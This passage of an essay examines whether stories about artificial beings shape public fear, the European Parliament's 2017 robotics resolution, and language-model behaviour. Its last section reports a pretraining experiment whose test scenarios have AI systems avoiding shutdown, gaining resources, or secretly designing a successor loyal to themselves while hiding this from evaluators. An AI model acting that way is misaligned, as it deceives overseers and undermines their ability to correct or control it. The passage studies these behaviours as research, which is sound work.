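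Detail makes the problem worse. Adding a detail to a scenario can't raise its probability and usually lowers it, because all the parts have to come true together. If a storyteller adds five details to an outline, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the full story is about a third as probable as the outline (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But Musa Giuliano warns that added details make a scenario *seem* more plausible, and that choosing an example carefully doesn't remove this effect.

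Neither Yudkowsky nor Musa Giuliano measured how strongly this bias affects beliefs about AI, which would require surveys and experiments. The bias can also make people underestimate some dangers. Somebody who grew up watching *The Terminator* may overrate the danger of armed robots and underrate dangers that no film has shown. Musa Giuliano's example is that a steel skeleton with a machine gun looks better on screen than something like grey goo, though the goo could do far more damage. Similarly, a person who expected AI to go wrong like Goethe's brooms would not have been looking for agents that set up a message board. Correcting for familiarity therefore means being more sceptical of the scenarios that are easy to picture and giving more thought to the rest, rather than lowering every estimate of AI risk by the same amount.

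A familiar plot can also make a minor event look like a warning. In 2017, headlines said Facebook had shut down AI agents because they had developed their own secret language. According to Musa Giuliano, the agents were chatbots that Facebook was training to negotiate with people. When they drifted away from ordinary English, the researchers adjusted the rewards to keep them grammatical. This would hardly have made the news without the old plot about creations conspiring against their makers.

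Musa Giuliano fears that after enough reports like these, people will stop listening to serious warnings, like the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He may be right, but the same test applies to his own example. Without the fable, his argument depends on the premise that false alarms about AI make people ignore later warnings. The fable isn't evidence for that premise, since the villagers stop listening only because somebody wrote the story that way.

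## Have the stories changed what people fear, what governments write or how AI systems behave?

A story can change what people believe even if it isn't evidence for anything, as the fable of the boy who cried wolf can. To show that a story had an effect, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without it, so they usually compare groups that differ only in whether they encountered the story. This is hard to do with the public, because nearly everybody has encountered *Frankenstein* in some form, and close to impossible with a parliament. It is much easier with a language model, because researchers can train the same design again on different text.

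### What people have heard

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works about intelligent machines and sorts what they express into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear. In three of these pairs, people hope that machines will free them from work but fear becoming redundant, hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity, and hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that human beings will then have no use for one another. Cave and Dihal treat control over the machines as what separates each hope from its fear. The apprentice's broom fits this well, because it is convenient until he can't stop it.

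This study looks only at stories. It shows which hopes and fears writers have expressed, but not whether readers got them from the stories, since a novelist can just as easily pick up a fear from readers.

*Scary Robots*, a survey by Cave and Coughlan from the same year, did question the public. It presented eight common narratives about AI, four optimistic and four pessimistic, to a nationally representative sample of people in the United Kingdom. It also asked them what AI was, how likely it was to affect people within their lifetimes, and whether they could influence it. Only 42 per cent gave a plausible definition of AI, and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. Respondents knew the narratives about automation best.

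The 25 per cent is the most suggestive figure. Most of the AI that British people used at the time had no body and ran in search engines and phones, so they probably didn't get the idea of a robot from using it. Films are an obvious possible source, but so are newspaper pictures, toys and car factories, and the survey can't separate them. People could likewise have learned about automation from their employers without reading Čapek.

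Even if the respondents who knew the gloomiest stories had also been the most worried, the stories might not have caused the worry, because worried people may seek out such stories or remember them better. Experiments can avoid this problem by controlling what each participant is told. A 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that cites Cave and Dihal reports that priming people's beliefs about an AI can make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. That is an effect on people's impression of a program, which is far from evidence that seeing *Fantasia* as a child changes someone's view of AI risk as an adult.

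Some scholars think the stories matter most through their effect on the people who build AI. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Singler says that most narratives about AI are written for and by young white men and that this directly influences AI researchers and their work. Researchers' allusions to stories are easy to find. Turing cited *Erewhon* when he talked about machines taking control, and Newell hoped to build an enchanted land. Such remarks show that a researcher knew a story, but not that he would have done different research without it.

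The Royal Society published the findings of four workshops on AI narratives, held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. The findings, which include suggestions for moving beyond the usual stories, come from discussions among the participants. They are good evidence of what informed people suspected, but the participants did not measure anyone's beliefs. Their discussions also covered only the English-speaking West.

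### Are robots less frightening in Japan?

If stories cause fear, people raised on different stories should fear different things. Nevejans (2016), a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, makes this argument in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. She writes that nobody should underestimate the influence of ancient Greek and Hebrew tales, particularly the golem, on Western society. In her account, the Far East doesn't share the Western fear of robots. Japan got a friendly picture of them after the Second World War from *Astro Boy*, a manga series about a robot, and in the Shinto view robots, like everything else, have souls.

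The contrast is popular, but Nevejans cites no survey for it, and her explanation includes both a comic and a religion, so the comic might have made no difference. She also says this is why South Korea thought early about the law and ethics of robots, but a Japanese comic and a Japanese religion don't readily explain a Korean statute. *Astro Boy* is also weak evidence for the power of ancient tales, because if one post-war series could settle how a country feels about robots, people's attitudes must be fairly easy to change. The West has had plenty of likeable robots too.

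Her history of the golem has a similar problem, because the story of the rampage in Prague dates from the nineteenth century and can't have frightened Europeans since antiquity. She also mentions causes of fear unrelated to folklore, including the prospect of job loss and the warnings about AI from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2014 and 2015.

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, makes a more careful version of the argument, using the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's work in Papua New Guinea. Trobriand Islanders told him that their ancestors had come out of the ground at particular places, and they used these stories to claim land. Schmer-Galunder thinks that technology companies also have origin stories, and that these rest on an older idea, found from Talos and Pandora onwards, that an artificial being will either serve its makers or turn on them. She suggests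 that this older idea may explain why people who expect AI to kill everybody and people who want to speed it up both assume it will arrive.

She doesn't test the suggestion. The Trobriand case is persuasive because the myth is about the same land that people are claiming, whereas technology founders rarely justify anything by citing Talos. She also writes that mid-twentieth-century science fiction in English has probably done most to shape Silicon Valley's stories, which would leave little for Greek myths to explain.

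Schmer-Galunder's examples from other traditions are still useful because they show how much the familiar plot leaves out. In Aboriginal songlines, ancestral spirits sing the world into existence in acts of creation that never quite finish, and the songs still help to settle who must look after which stretch of country. She also cites Daoist cosmology, in which life emerges from a void without a single ruler, and Afrofuturism, which imagines technology as a way out of injustice. Somebody who began with songlines might ask who has to look after a machine before asking whether it will rebel, but she doesn't investigate whether people raised on them do.

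### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission to propose laws on robots. Its first recital (one of the lettered reasons given before the requests) names Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robot, and states that "people have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines". Members passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

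Lawyers noticed the recital, and SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017) remarked that one couldn't be sure whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislator. But the recital uses the stories as evidence that people have long wanted to build such things, rather than as warnings. This fits the story of Pygmalion, in which the statue harms nobody.

The drafts can show whether the stories influenced the text beyond the first page. Delvaux's draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), went to the legal affairs committee in May 2016. Nevejans finished her comments on it that October, four months before the vote.

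| Subject | Delvaux's draft | Nevejans's advice | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four stories | Named in the first recital | Beware of the fear they have left behind | Same wording |
| AI surpassing human intellect | Could threaten our control of "its own creation" and the survival of the species | The need for control is worth repeating | Could happen in the long term; no consequence named |
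| The term "smart robot" | Used | Drop it, because it will alarm people | Still used |
| Asimov's Laws | Addressed to designers until robots become self-aware | Wrong to mention them | Still addressed to designers; self-awareness gone |
| "Electronic persons" | An option, with rights and obligations | Reject the idea | An option for the long run, with liability for damage |

Delvaux's sentence about humanity losing control of its own creation comes closer than any other to the moral that AI-risk writers draw from these tales. The Parliament cut that sentence but kept the names from the stories. If the stories had been driving the politics, the Parliament would probably have kept the warning too.

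Some of the requests sound like lessons from the story of Elijah of Chełm's golem. The resolution says that people must have control over intelligent machines at all times. The version on the European Parliament's website includes a model licence that tells designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" and a code of conduct that asks for robots whose actions users can undo. But there is no evidence that the stories led to these requests. The resolution doesn't connect them with any story, and factories had emergency stop buttons long before anyone in Brussels wrote about robots.

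Asimov's Laws are the clearest case of fiction entering the argument. One of the Parliament's recitals says that designers, producers and operators must regard the Laws as directed at them, because nobody can convert the Laws into machine code. Nevejans objected that the Laws were a literary device, kept vague to make better plots, and that Asimov meant them for robots, not people. Dihal has a similar complaint about a 100-page US Navy report that refers to the Laws, and told the University of Cambridge that this was "slightly terrifying". But a reference is a weak form of influence. The Parliament's recital imposes no duties, and where the code of conduct says that robots should not harm a human, it quotes the doctors' maxim "first, do no harm" rather than Asimov's Laws.

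The idea of electronic persons was the most controversial. The resolution asks the Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated robots their own legal status, so that they could be responsible for the damage they cause. Nevejans wrote that supporters of the idea had a fanciful vision of robots from novels and cinema. She objected to the reliance on science fiction again in an open letter to the Commission in March 2018 (RENFORCE Blog, 2018).

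She may be right about some of the supporters, but the resolution gives a more practical reason. Existing law compensates victims by tracing damage to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it, and the Parliament feared that this would fail for robots that learn and decide for themselves. Electronic personhood comes last in a list of options that begins with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. None of the four stories in the first recital involves a creature paying damages. The closest precedent in the older sources is probably Rabbi Emden's question about whether a golem counts towards the ten men needed for prayer, which the resolution doesn't mention.

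The proposal to make robots legal persons would not be wrong just because it came from films, even if it did. Nevejans has a better argument against it. A company can be a legal person because human beings act for it. If a human being also acts for the robot, the new status achieves nothing, and if nobody does, the law would be relying on a machine without a will of its own to take part in legal life.

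A 2017 commentary from the University of Oxford noted that the study uses cultural ideas about robots to justify its approach. Nevejans believed that old tales had made Europeans afraid, so she advised legislators to avoid a phrase that might alarm them, though the Parliament kept it. Partly to calm the same fear, she also proposed controls on dangerous research, including research into self-replicating robots. Stories could shape a law through such advice even if they had never frightened the public, because the advice depends only on what the adviser thinks the stories have done.

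### Manifestos and thresholds

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, study stories in a looser sense, the accounts that movements give of where AI is heading. They compare three manifestos: MIRI's statement of the danger from superintelligence, Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with the harm AI already does to marginalised people. They examine the future each text promotes, its expected winners and losers, the role it gives technology, and how much choice it leaves people. In their reading, all three treat the future as more or less fixed unless everybody adopts the proposed remedy, which is a global off switch for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and community control for the institute.

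They find the same habit in official policy. The 2023 US executive order applied special rules to models trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, which they say assumes that more computation means more danger. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes in advance, as though a system's risk stayed the same wherever people used it.

These are fair criticisms of the rules, but they don't show that a manifesto influenced them. Officials need a trigger they can check before a model is on sale, and the amount of computation is one of the few things they can measure. MIRI's manifesto dates from 2025, two years after the order, so at most the order drew on earlier versions of its ideas. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest interviewing the people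 involved.

A comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany found that all four governments present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Local folklore is unlikely to explain a view that all four share, and they could have got it from the same companies.

### Models that read about AI

Much of the text that language models learn from is now about AI. Some researchers suspect that a model bases its behaviour as an assistant partly on the descriptions of AIs in that text, including AIs that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. A model could imitate HAL without treating HAL as a real computer, if it had learned what usually comes next when a computer in a text faces disconnection. If these researchers are right, writing about dangerous AI could make AI a little more dangerous, a possibility called self-fulfilling misalignment.

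Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each version read about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) before any training as an assistant:

- The first read ordinary text, mostly from the web, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- The second read the same kind of text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL. The blocklist caught about 9 per cent of the material.
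- The third read ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of machine-written documents in which AI systems do the wrong thing.
- The fourth read ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of machine-written documents in which AI systems face similar situations and do the right thing.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action would always help with almost any goal, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. One scenario came from *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an AI secretly builds its successor to serve itself. In the scenario, the model has to design its own successor, and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The machine-written documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues kept the other 1,503, which they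 based on textbooks, out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

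This is evidence of causation, because the researchers chose what each version was trained on. The evidence is stronger for good examples than for bad ones. The version trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned action about half the time, as would a model picking at random between the two actions. Those documents also made no difference in scenarios they didn't cover. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, and it was almost as large in new scenarios.

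Removing the AI discussion also helped, by 14 points in one set of scenarios and 18 in the other. This suggests the ordinary mixture of writing about AI does some harm to a model like this one. But the blocklist removed news and research as well as fiction, and praise as well as alarm, so the result doesn't show which of them was responsible. The machine-written documents were just as mixed, including research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, passages of science fiction and summaries of film plots. These figures therefore don't show whether a film does more damage than a technical paper. They also don't measure the effect of stories about Goethe's broom or the golem, because Tice and colleagues set out to vary writing about AI.

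Companies don't release models without further training, so Tice and colleagues trained all four versions in the same way to behave as assistants. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Contrary to the simple hypothesis, the version trained on text about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it. However, when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm remained after the assistant training.

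The models were far smaller than those companies sell, and training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance. Choosing an answer in a quiz is also very different from breaking into another company's computers. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack did not cover training, so it can't show whether anything those agents had read about AI contributed.

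The result matters particularly to AI-risk writers because the training text suspected of making models behave badly includes their own work as well as science fiction. It gives them little reason to stop writing about the danger. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked far better than removing the subject, and lowered the models' average score on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Many of these examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, which would be hard to write without mentioning the danger. Lucian's Tychiades wanted the old men to stop telling frightening stories in front of the boys. These experiments favour adding other stories to the frightening ones, and a team called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands for some of the training.
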